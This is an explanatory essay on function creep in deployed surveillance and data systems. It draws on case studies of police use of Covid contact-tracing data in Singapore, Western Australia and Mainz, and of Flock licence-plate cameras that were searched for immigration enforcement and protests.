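# Function creep in deployed AI systems and how to detect it

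## What function creep is, and what it is not

Flock, an American company, hung its first roadside camera in Atlanta in 2017 after a string of smash-and-grab thefts in its chief executive's neighbourhood, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police departments have since used Flock's number-plate cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people, by typing in descriptions such as "person on skateboard".

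Function creep happens when an organisation brings in a system for one purpose and, over time, people use it for others that nobody openly decided on. Writers on surveillance and data protection use the term constantly but for a long time hardly ever defined it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

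A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it can do. The teaching page *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is the declared purpose, the use that the organisation announced or got approval for at the start. Much of the argument about function creep is about who should decide what counts as proper.

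The change is hard to notice because it comes in steps, each of which looks much like the one before. Koops lists slowness, invisibility and stealth among the connotations of "creep", but function creep doesn't require anyone to hide anything. A company may announce every step in a press release, and people can still miss that the steps add up to a different system.

"Transformative" refers to that difference in kind. In July 2025 Stanley (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported that Flock, which officers had used to look up cars that had already come to their attention, was apparently beginning to analyse driving patterns for signs of suspicious behaviour. Papers, Please! (2025), a civil-liberties site, distinguished between an investigation that starts from a lawful suspicion and a dragnet that exists to produce one. Both sources are campaigners against the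 technology, but the distinction holds whatever one thinks of Flock, because an officer should have a reason before looking up a plate and a pattern detector supplies one only after the search.

The change is contestable because people could reasonably object to it and would probably have wanted the chance. Koops uses this to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation, since the worry is partly about the new use and partly about the failure to acknowledge that it needed discussion. A contestable change may still turn out to be good.

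### Neighbouring problems

People often use the term "function creep" for other problems with deployed systems too. The most important one to distinguish is individual misuse, in which one user breaks the organisation's own rules. A police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities have charged or accused over unauthorised use of plate readers, 26 of them for spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice (2026), a civil-liberties law firm, has found well over 100 incidents, but its count also includes wrongful stops and other misconduct.

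Institutional drift occurs when a whole organisation changes what it uses a system for and its staff regard the new use as normal. Suppose a police department starts running plate searches to settle disputes over parking permits. The supervisor knows about the searches, and officers log the reason for them.

Individual misuse and function creep call for different methods of detection. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that scans officers' searches for suspicious activity, such as repeated queries about one vehicle or queries by off-duty officers. It would probably flag six hundred searches on one family, but miss a hundred on-duty officers who each run a single search for a new kind of reason, because none of them stands out from the others.

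The line between individual misuse and function creep can blur. Coty Wayne Hall, an officer in Niceville, Florida, lost his job after an internal investigation found 192 inappropriate searches. He told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department used the system improperly. His chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. If Hall was right, misuse was becoming normal practice in the department, and a check for officers who used the system differently from their colleagues would have found little.

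Drift may also be more likely in one direction than the other. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, studied six state and county systems and argues that welfare tools slide from helping people towards policing them more easily than they slide back. His explanation is that money saved and violations caught fit into a budget report, while a prevented crisis is hard to demonstrate. He reserves the term function creep for systems that take on additional jobs, and treats this shift within an existing job as a separate process. His most striking case is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. It was switched on by one administrative decision, but undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Since Michigan designed MiDAS to catch fraud from the outset, the case is better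 evidence that such systems are hard to reverse than that they drift.

A data breach involves an outsider who gets in without permission, such as a thief who copies a city's license plate scans and sells them. The city's own use of the scans does not change. Function creep can happen even when everyone involved has authorized access.

A new product feature is function creep only if it lets the user do something of a different kind. An update that helps a camera read number plates in heavy rain improves how it does its old job, but a search box for people's clothing lets the user look for people as well as vehicles.

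Falling accuracy causes more confusion, because engineers also call that "drift". Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that the usual accuracy test assumes that the data a model receives in use will resemble its training data, which is often untrue. A plate reader that starts misreading plates when a state introduces a new design has an accuracy problem, but its purpose has not changed.

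Finally, an openly debated change of policy is not function creep. For example, a city council might publish a proposal to use plate readers for parking enforcement, hold a hearing and vote. Opponents may detest the result, but they know what changed and which officials they can vote against.

### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, addresses function creep through the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b). An organisation must collect personal data for a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose, and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. For example, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa can presumably use it to arrange a repair, but not sell it to an insurer that prices burglary risk.

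The rule therefore allows some new uses, and a separate legal test determines which are compatible. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, complains that it is not always clear what makes a purpose incompatible. Some lawyers want to build the limit into police software, so that the program pauses when a use looks incompatible until a person approves it. Kornweitz objects that pausing also does harm, for instance to someone who can't get their documents until the processing finishes.

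Police and security exceptions are the larger weakness. Kornweitz writes that broad mandates let law-enforcement and intelligence agencies override the principle in the name of national security, and that police may obtain data from bodies such as immigration services this way. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that even when the British government regulates AI, it still exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules. There are reasons for such exceptions, because a detective cannot know in advance which records will matter and a suspect will not consent. But the exceptions weaken the principle more than the small amount of text they take up would suggest. An agency with a legal power to demand data is not bound by the collecting organisation's promise about how the data would be used, and it can often do far more to the person concerned than that organisation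 could.

Outside Europe, there may be few rules to make exceptions to. According to The Washington Post, the United States has no federal law on the use of license plate readers, only a patchwork of state laws. Flock's contracts limit police departments to "bona fide investigations" of crime, a phrase broad enough to cover most uses a department might later think of.

### Four routes to a new use

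A new law can open existing data to new uses. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* traces this in American prescription drug monitoring programmes (PDMPs), databases that began as healthcare tools for prescribers. They were connected to pharmacy boards across the country, then state laws opened them to the police, and in many places they now serve as criminal-investigation databases, though the records did not change. Legislatures passed those laws in public, so each one, taken alone, looks like an open change of policy. The case for calling this function creep is that no one voted on the whole sequence, and that it affected patients whose prescriptions were already in the database.

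Access to a system can also spread to new users, even if its owner keeps using it exactly as before. Flock lets a police department share its camera data with other agencies, including ones in other states. Coin Center, a policy group, argues that this seems to make local departments part of a "quasi-national surveillance effort". The newsletter of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that data from the network was shared illegally with ICE, the federal immigration agency.

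Sometimes the system's output stays the same but its consequences change. Tan and colleagues give the example of a slightly inaccurate program that scores essays. It does little damage when it gives feedback on ungraded homework, more when it sets school grades, and a great deal when it marks the national exam that decides who goes to university. The newsletter No Neutral Ground, a thin source, describes a similar path for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to rate defendants. Its use spread from identifying who might benefit from treatment to guiding bail and then sentencing, and each extension seemed reasonable on its own.

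A software update can give a deployed system new abilities. In August 2025, Flock said it would let police search its records in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). The company also announced that cameras that had supplied still photographs would provide live feeds and 15-second clips, according to the ACLU of South Dakota. A council that approved a plate reader may now have a video camera as a result.

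Someone who monitors only the software will usually find an update of that kind in the release notes, but will miss a subpoena, a sharing agreement between two police forces, or a judge who starts using a treatment score as a reason to send someone to prison.

### What AI changes

Function creep is older than AI, but AI removes an obstacle that slowed it. Years of footage were of limited use for a new purpose when someone had to watch them, which worked as a safeguard even though nobody had written it down as one. In *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, reposted by beSpacific, the ACLU's Jay Stanley says software can now search huge amounts of video the way it searches big text files, down to T-shirts, tattoos and bumper stickers. According to Bloomberg Law, Flock's newer tool returns a few dozen relevant images within seconds. A recording can therefore gain uses that were impractical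 when it was made, and the longer an organisation keeps its recordings, the more of them the next software update can open to new uses.

The other change concerns the idea of a function itself. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic on how the tools that assess credit risk and spot customers about to change phone company work equally well in the hunt for terrorists. Andrejevic thought this made function creep "all but irresistible". A general-purpose language model, which can summarise, translate, rank and write code, does not even have a single proper function to depart from. Suppose a council buys access to one to summarise planning applications, and a year later staff are asking it which objectors are likely to sue. The model is the same, and perhaps the contract is too, so the change can be detected only by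 comparing the new use with a description of what the council meant to do with the model. This is why the EU's AI Act ties many duties to a system's "intended purpose".

### The case against the word

Kornweitz argues that the concept of function creep is misleading. Face recognition and similar systems are built to be repurposed, he says, so treating each new use as a surprising lapse wrongly implies that someone had the system under control in the first place. Calling a new use "creep" also treats the original purpose as the standard, when that purpose may have reflected the interests of whoever was powerful enough to set it. And a definition that requires a change in what the system does can miss real harm. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad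 government would take them for American informants. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the database of aid recipients, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk.

Many later uses are also beneficial. Kornweitz's example is the work of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined an algorithm that gave patients health-risk scores. It used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need, and because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. The researchers found this by using the system in a way its makers had not built in. The example is slightly odd, since a published audit is the opposite of stealthy, but it does show that keeping a system to its original purpose is not good in itself. Flock's chief executive points to more than a million criminal investigations that the company says it helped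 in a single year, and calls officers' misuse of the cameras an acceptable trade-off.

Koops concedes that the term is pejorative but defends its use in argument. Someone who calls something function creep claims that an apparently smooth extension is really a change in kind, and demands the debate that did not happen. On this reading, an organisation can rebut the accusation by showing that the new use was always part of the purpose, or that it asked the people affected. Showing that the new use works is not enough, because people may have had no chance to refuse even a beneficial use.

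## Covid contact-tracing data in police investigations

Contact-tracing apps make a good first case because their declared purpose was narrow. In 2020 and 2021, governments asked people to record whom they had been near, or which restaurants they had visited, so that health officials could warn anyone exposed to the virus. The apps contained little that most people would call AI, but officials had publicly and repeatedly named one purpose for the data, and police in Singapore, Western Australia and the German city of Mainz then sought it for investigations. In all three places the police went through official channels, and someone senior defended the request as lawful.

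### TraceTogether in Singapore

TraceTogether, a phone app or small token, used Bluetooth to record which other devices had been nearby for a prolonged period. It did not record location. Each device kept its own encrypted list of encounters and erased entries after 25 days. From at least mid-2020, several ministers promised that the data would be used only to trace Covid contacts, according to a speech in Parliament by the opposition Workers' Party (2021).

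On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could also use the data. Desmond Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that section 20 of the code allows the police to order anyone to produce data. No law exempted TraceTogether, so an officer could require a person to hand over the phone or token. Balakrishnan had given some of the assurances himself, and said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

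The Workers' Party wanted to know why nobody else in government had corrected Balakrishnan for so many months. Somebody could have, because the police had already used their power to request TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told Parliament in February 2021 that they had requested it once, over a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, relayed a newspaper report that the victim was a man stabbed while jogging, and dated the police request to May 2020 too. *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, a study of attitudes to the app, dates Balakrishnan's promise, which contradicted the police power, to June. If both dates are right, the police had already requested the data when he made that promise.

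*Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)* (Singh, 2021) reproduces an exchange in which the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the police would use the data only for very serious offences but conceded that the legislation did not require this. After a public outcry, MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) announced an urgent bill to give this limit legal force, and Parliament passed it on 2 February. The law restricts police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape, and only Parliament can change the list. Tan added that an officer of at least inspector rank would have to make each request, that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it, and that the police would log who opened the data. An officer who used the data for a lesser offence would be committing a crime.

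The Workers' Party supported the bill. The smaller Progress Singapore Party opposed it, and its member Leong Mun Wai urged the government to "keep to its original promise" (Fan, 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*).

Because Parliament voted openly, later police use under the law was not function creep. The vote even solved most of the problem of people who had joined under the old promise. Because devices erased encounters after 25 days, by the end of February the lists on people's phones contained only meetings that had taken place under the new law. (The government kept a separate copy of what close contacts had uploaded.)

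Members first tried to widen the list in the same debate. Several asked Tan to add offences such as "outrage of modesty" (Singapore's legal term for molestation) and crimes against vulnerable people. He agreed that the data would help solve them but said they were less serious than the offences in the seven categories.

The limits set by the list held, and the police seem to have had little interest in the data anyway. In *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, Shanmugam (2022) reported in April 2022 that they had made no request since the first. According to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (MDDI, 2024), a statement from the digital ministry, the government had deleted all the contact-tracing data by 1 February 2024 except the data from the May 2020 murder. The police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone later challenges the conviction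 or sentence, although by Tan's account the investigation got nothing useful from it.

### SafeWA in Western Australia

WA Health, Western Australia's health department, launched the SafeWA check-in system in November 2020. Customers scanned a QR code at the door of a shop or bar, and the system stored their name, phone number, the venue and the time. By the end of May 2021, it had more than 1.9 million registered users. Public messages said that the data was for contact tracing only, but the privacy policy, which users had to accept, said that the department might disclose it to law enforcement.

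WA Police applied for SafeWA data on 14 December 2020, within weeks of the app's launch. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*, which summarises a report by the state's Auditor General, reports that by the end of May 2021 there had been six orders, issued by justices of the peace under the Criminal Investigation Act 2006, and one request without an order. The investigations included a murder and a stabbing, but also a possible quarantine breach and an assault that had cut someone's lip. This came to light in March 2021 because auditors reviewing the app asked WA Health who had been given access. No police force or ministry had volunteered the information.

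The premier, Mark McGowan, learned of the practice in April and asked the police to stop, but they refused. The police commissioner, Chris Dawson, told him that officers may lawfully access any information unless a law expressly forbids it, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. Two of the seven applications date from May, after McGowan knew. The public found out in mid-June, when the government introduced a bill to keep the police out of the data. Parliament passed the bill.

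Accounts differ on how often the police obtained data. McGowan and Dawson both spoke of two occasions, but the auditor found that WA Health had supplied data in response to three orders. Dawson also mentioned a third request, in which he had intervened. Most likely, WA Health sent data three times and Dawson did not count the request in which he intervened, though neither he nor the auditor says so outright. WA Health does not seem to have followed a consistent rule, since it supplied no data for an application of 24 February but did supply data for one of 10 March.

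In his defence, Dawson said the police had obtained information "twice out of 249 million transactions". This is misleading because it compares police requests with individual check-ins, and one request can cover everyone who was in a bar on a given evening.

Dawson's other, better defence was that the terms and conditions allowed disclosure for a lawful reason when he signed up. On Koops's reading, that could rebut a charge of function creep. But the head of the government that ran the app said it should only be used for contact tracing, and Dawson agreed that ministers had made this "very clear". When a privacy policy and a public campaign describe different purposes, it seems fairer to hold the government to the purpose in the campaign, because that is the one people heard.

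The auditor also found that WA Health did not monitor SafeWA's access logs, so it could easily have missed an employee looking up a neighbour. Data collected for other purposes was also being used for contact tracing. The department was drawing on public-transport card records, police data on border-crossing passes and CCTV footage, and had not told the public enough about it. Fewer people would object to that use, but passengers had not bought travel cards for contact tracing.

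### The Luca app in Mainz

Western Australia had to improvise a law restricting the use of contact data, but Germany already had one. From November 2020, section 28a of its Infection Protection Act barred the use of this data for anything except tracing infections. Luca, a privately developed check-in app, also kept guest lists encrypted unless both the venue and the local health office agreed to open them, and then only the health office was permitted to see the names, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022).

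In late November 2021, a man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz and died a few days later. Police, with the public prosecutor's agreement, asked the health office for the restaurant's Luca list to find witnesses, and the office sent it.

Press reports in January 2022 said that police had contacted 21 guests through the Luca app. The state's data protection commissioner gave the same figure in his first statement, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). His annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2023), corrects it. The Luca list held 48 people, some of whom police contacted. The figure of 21 refers to the paper contact forms that officers collected at the restaurant at the same time.

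Accounts differ on how the health office opened the list. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy) cites reports that the office simulated an infection at the restaurant at the request of the police. The technology site 9to5Mac guessed that the police had got a restaurant employee to falsely report a positive test. The commissioner's annual report describes only a request and a password-protected spreadsheet. If the office did simulate an infection, the encryption worked as designed but did not protect the data, because the office that held the key used it under a false pretext.

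The prosecutors in Mainz said they had lacked a legal basis and regretted the episode. The commissioner found the access unlawful and lodged a formal objection with the state's justice ministry. But the prosecutors' superiors in Koblenz then reviewed the file and concluded that the access had been lawful, the justice minister told legislators (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 24. März 2022*, 2022).

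The Koblenz office had also examined cases in which police used paper contact lists after the ban took effect. It approved in two investigations of attempted killings and one of gang theft, because it judged the crimes serious enough to outweigh the guests' privacy. It disapproved in a case where police identified a man who had sexually insulted a waitress from the contact slip he had filled in. The commissioner read the statute as a flat prohibition, while the senior prosecutors treated it as one consideration among several. A written limit gives much less protection if the people it binds can weigh it against the importance of their own work.

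By then the dispute had little practical importance left, because the state had stopped requiring restaurants to register guests and had cancelled its contract for Luca. The state had been getting little for its money. Each health office had used the app for between zero and five contact tracings from April to October 2021, according to papers of the state parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz.

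### The argument for police use, and the reply

Shanmugam argued for access by asking Parliament to imagine a murder in which the police chose not to seek relevant information held on a TraceTogether token. He asked how the victim's family and the rest of the country would react, and thought someone might even take the police to court for failing to use a power they had. Balakrishnan added that the police can already obtain phone and bank records, which are also sensitive. Tan described a hypothetical terrorist attack in which the encounter data might lead officers to the rest of the cell before it struck again.

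These arguments are worth taking seriously, because a detective's phone call to someone who was in the same restaurant is a small intrusion compared with a murder.

The comparison with bank records is weaker than it looks, though. People need bank accounts and will keep them whatever the police do with the statements, but an encounter log is useful only if people choose to carry it, and many had agreed to do so relying on a promise. Gerald Giam, a Workers' Party legislator quoted by The Edge Singapore, predicted that suspicion of other uses would "surely lead to lower adoption and usage". If he is right, the police gain an occasional lead, but the health service cannot send some warnings it would otherwise have sent. Nobody can identify the people who fall ill as a result, so nobody can cite their families in Parliament.

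The argument from the victim's family also sets no limit on which crimes justify using the data. The family of someone who has been molested could make the same appeal, and members of parliament made it on such families' behalf within a month. In Western Australia, which had no list of crimes for which police could use the data, police had sought it even for a case involving a cut lip.

The Workers' Party also doubted that the data would be much help. People switch off Bluetooth or leave their tokens at home, so the log of encounters is incomplete, and a detective cannot tell whether a missing encounter went unrecorded or never happened. Singapore's only request for the data was fruitless, which fits that view, but one case isn't enough to settle it.

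### What happened to trust and take-up

Giam's prediction can be partly checked, and the participation figures show no mass withdrawal. When Balakrishnan spoke in January 2021, 78% of residents took part in TraceTogether. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that by 30 April about 92% of people over the age of six took part, and only 1,155 had asked to leave.

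Enrolment in TraceTogether is a poor measure of trust because using it went from voluntary to mandatory during the pandemic. People who needed the token to enter a shopping centre would keep it whatever they thought of the police. Enrolment also counts people who left the token in a drawer.

*Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* analysed free-text answers from 5,206 interviews over eight months. From July to December 2020, people's comments on data security were mainly about location tracking, which TraceTogether did not do. Afterwards, they were about the Criminal Procedure Code. People rarely discuss procedural statutes, so this suggests that the disclosure reached well beyond those who follow parliamentary debates. In remarks published in RSIS's *Coronavirus* (2021), Teo Yi-Ling, a security researcher, said that citizens felt they had been "baited and switched".

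Other evidence links trust to take-up in general. A survey covered in *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* found that people with more confidence in the government were more likely to have adopted TraceTogether, while the number of local cases made no difference. *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* found that people who trusted the government saw more benefit in the app and worried less about privacy. One of its interviewees, a 24-year-old woman who did not trust the government, mentioned the police affair among several other worries, unprompted or nearly so. This evidence is correlational. It makes Giam's mechanism plausible, but it does not show how many people, if any, stopped carrying a working device because of what they heard in January 2021.

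### A design with no list to hand over

Some countries avoided the problem by building apps that left very little data for the police to request. Apple and Google jointly produced software for these apps. Phones exchange codes over Bluetooth, and each phone stores the codes it receives. Health officials publish a list of codes belonging to people who have tested positive, and every phone downloads the list and warns its owner if any of the stored codes are on it. No data goes to the government without the user's permission, as 9to5Mac explains, and the software does not track where anyone has been.

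TraceTogether also stored encounters on the phone, so storage location alone does not explain the difference. *Contact Tracing Apps* classes it as a hybrid of centralised and decentralised design. Its central part was a government register that linked the codes to people. Balakrishnan said in his answer on deregistration that once the server deleted a user's registration details, nobody could decrypt the data that the user's device had given to others. An officer with a seized token could therefore get names with the government's help, but an officer with a phone running the Apple-Google software would find codes and no register to look them up in.

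Venue check-ins, the source of the data police used in Perth and Mainz, can also be matched on the phone. Britain's NHS COVID-19 app did this by comparing the venues a person had visited with a list of affected venues, according to *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*. Health offices therefore had no guest list to share.

This protection also limits contact tracing. If officials cannot see who was exposed, they can't phone those people, check that they are isolating or work out how an outbreak spread. Singapore wanted its contact tracers to be able to do such things. But a state that chooses a central register for good medical reasons should assume that the police will eventually ask for it. Any promise not to use the register depends on everyone who later controls it, a risk the state can avoid by choosing an app that never creates a register.

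### The first request from outside

In all three cases, the first request for the data from outside the health service was a warning sign, and it came long before the public heard of the case. In Singapore that request probably came in May 2020, more than seven months before the parliamentary answer. In Western Australia it came on 14 December 2020, three months before the auditors' question and six months before the new law.

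For Luca the date is unknown, but it was almost certainly earlier than the Mainz case. Culture4life, the company behind the app, told reporters that it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely turned them down. An earlier warning sign came in the summer of 2020, when Bavarian police used restaurants' paper contact lists for unrelated investigations, as an expert recalled in Science Media Center's *Luca-App*. The expert suggested that police would want Luca's data too, quoting a German saying that where there is a trough, the pigs will gather.

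The first request to use data for a new purpose is easy to notice, which makes it a more useful sign of function creep than almost any statistic. Three releases among some 249 million check-ins would not show up in a chart of SafeWA use, but staff would notice a police order. A refused request is as informative as a granted one, because it shows that another organisation has thought of a use for the data and may come back with a stronger legal power. WA Health had received at least three applications by the time the auditors asked in March 2021.

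## Licence-plate readers: from stolen cars to immigration, protests and noise complaints

New uses of licence-plate readers are hard to notice because police forces search one another's cameras all the time, and a search for a new purpose looks much like the rest. Police requests for contact-tracing data, by contrast, were unusual enough for health officials to notice. According to EFF, which is suing San Jose over the searches with the ACLU of Northern California, San Jose's police and other Californian agencies searched the city's plate records 3,965,519 times between June 2024 and June 2025, or more than 10,000 times a day.

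Police departments usually present the cameras as a tool against serious crime. When Ridgeland, Mississippi, first installed them, its police chief told the press they helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence". EFF later found that Ridgeland officers had used the network for employment background checks, a "residency" enquiry and a complaint about music.

### From one camera to a nationwide search

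Plate readers are much older than Flock. *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, 2026), traces them to Britain in the mid-1970s, where they were first used in terrorism investigations. Flock added a cheap, solar-powered camera that connects wirelessly to other users' cameras.

The camera photographs every passing vehicle, whether or not anyone suspects the driver of anything. AI software turns the picture into a text record of the plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack, bumper sticker or broken window. Flock stores this record in a central database, along with the time and place. Officers can search the database by plate or by description. According to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, users can also put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert when the car drives by. The software reportedly lets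 them list the vehicles that have visited a location, flag repeat visitors and find cars that often travel near each other.

Each customer has its own network and decides who else may search it. A police department can keep its data to itself, share it with agencies it names, or open it to all agencies within a certain distance, in the same state or across the country. To share nationwide, it ticks one box in a settings menu. Shops and neighbourhood associations also buy cameras, and some pass their data to the police, including Home Depot and Lowe's. Flock says these private customers cannot search police data.

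Sharing lets an officer in one town search thousands of networks at once, and officers commonly do so with no reason to think the car has left the area. Flock logs who ran each search, when they ran it, how many networks and cameras it covered, what the officer looked for and the reason the officer typed. The audit reports it gives customers do not include the search results.

In 2022 the ACLU reported that Flock, by its own count, operated in 1,400 cities and photographed more than a billion vehicles a month. By August 2026 the company claimed more than 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities, according to *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026), a local news report on Pew's analysis. *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, puts the monthly total at 20 billion. If these figures are right, the number of places has grown about fourfold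 and the number of photographs perhaps twentyfold, so a car is now much more likely to pass several cameras on one trip. Outsiders cannot confirm the network's size because Flock does not publish a full list of locations. Volunteers had mapped 109,577 cameras by mid-September, and another researcher's map shows as many as 175,000.

The network is also spreading to schools and colleges. *Flock Cameras Now Have Their Eye On Students* (Wieland, 2026) counts more than 100 public school systems and some 150 colleges with the cameras, though some are now opting out. In Nevada, *Clark County School District has tapped into Flock license plate reader cameras* (Aldrete, 2026) describes emails that show a push to keep adding features. If a school district shares its cameras nationwide, any nationwide search by an officer will include the school car park, whatever the officer is looking for.

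### Three routes for immigration agencies

Washington state is a useful place to study who reaches local data because a state law, the Keep Washington Working Act, bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. UWCHR compared two records from police departments in the state: the list of organisations each department had agreed to share its network with, and the log of searches outsiders had actually run on it. The researchers found three routes to the data, which they call the front door, the back door and the side door.

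At least eight Washington agencies had the US Border Patrol on their lists for direct sharing at some point in 2025. In the city of Yakima, a detailed record shows sharing with two federal agencies, the Border Patrol and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), starting at 6.03 pm on 19 May. A shorter list from the same day omits both, perhaps because it was produced earlier in the day, and so does a third list from late August. A resident who received only one of those two lists would not have learned about the sharing from it.

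Back-door access is access that the local agency had not explicitly authorised. Border Patrol searches appear in the logs of at least ten police departments that did not have the agency on their sharing lists. Across the state, dozens of users ran these searches from at least 9 May to 24 August 2025. The reasons they gave included "immigration" and "USBP", the agency's initials, as well as some that suggest criminal cases, such as "narcotics trafficking". UWCHR could not establish whether Flock had opened the network to the Border Patrol or the departments had turned on nationwide sharing without realising that it included the Border Patrol. Either way, the departments seem never to have decided to work with the Border Patrol.

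In total, the Border Patrol searched the data of at least 17 Washington agencies. UWCHR had incoming search logs from only 22 agencies, so the true number may be higher. The 17 do not include Arlington and Sunnyside, two of the eight agencies with direct sharing, because the researchers did not get their logs.

In side-door access, a local officer runs the search and passes on the result. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office made two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. UWCHR thinks this almost certainly broke state law. A few other cases are harder to judge, such as searches that police in Kent logged as "HSI assist". HSI has traditionally investigated crimes such as trafficking and child exploitation, but since January 2025 the government has diverted HSI's entire investigations division, reportedly about 90% of its staff, to helping with deportations.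 An officer who helps HSI with what looks like a criminal case may therefore be helping to deport someone.

These favours can be very informal. UWCHR cites a local blog, DivestSPD, which reported that federal agents emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 to ask if somebody could run a plate for them, and that officers from several departments in western Washington did so.

Most of the side-door searches came from outside Washington. Police in other states ran thousands of searches that reached Washington cameras and gave reasons such as "immigration", "ICE" or "criminal alien". In many places, police can legally help with immigration enforcement. Washington's law restricts only its own officers, so it doesn't stop police in other states from searching the same records.

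Only Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County had logs with neither Border Patrol searches nor immigration searches by other police. UWCHR suggests this is because they shared only within the state. That is plausible for Olympia and Mount Vernon, but the study's appendix lists out-of-state organisations on Kittitas County's sharing list, and the county's log covers only one month. The police in Renton and Prosser had no out-of-state organisations on their lists, but the Border Patrol still searched their cameras. Sharing narrowly probably helps, but a department can't tell from its sharing list alone who has been searching its cameras.

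### The undisclosed pilot

The Border Patrol searches in Washington were part of a larger episode. In August 2025 journalists in Colorado discovered that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, had searched the data of Flock customers who had not intended to share it with the federal government. Flock then disclosed a pilot programme. CBP had no contract with the company, but it had asked many police departments to share data directly, and many had agreed.

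That account implied limited access, but 404 Media compared the records and found no functional difference between the cameras CBP could search and Flock's whole nationwide network. Flock admitted it had "communicated poorly" and "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". It moved federal users into a separate category and said statewide and nationwide sharing would no longer include them.

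It is not certain how long the access lasted. EFF dates the trial to the first half of 2025, but the Border Patrol's searches in the Washington logs peaked in July and August. Either the trial ran longer than EFF says, or the Border Patrol kept its access after the trial ended.

In June 2025, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said of who decides how the data is shared: "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." By then, the Border Patrol was already searching data from departments that had not chosen to share with it, and some departments evidently did not know that they had made any decision. A local crime-fighting system thus became a source for federal immigration enforcement without any organisation openly deciding that it should.

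Flock's separate category has not stopped immigration agencies from getting the data through local officers, some of whom have lent them logins, according to EFF. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026), published in November 2026, cites an ACLU lawyer's estimate that ICE agents had obtained thousands of lookups by asking state and local police. Some three dozen politicians had complained about the practice to ICE's acting director in October. A spokesperson said Flock is the only major plate-reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security. That may well be true, but local officers can run searches for immigration agents without one.

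*Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE, and that the help can include Flock data. Cities that bought the cameras could have foreseen this. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) notes that the ACLU of Northern California explained in 2019 how ICE was using plate data from a system run by Motorola, a Flock competitor.

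### What officers gave as their reasons

The broadest evidence of why agencies search licence-plate data comes from EFF, which gathered logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for entries in which the officer's words showed the purpose of the search.

More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 of them. Nineteen agencies searched in connection with the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration in June and October 2025. Officers in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. Three agencies searched for members of Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that practises civil disobedience.

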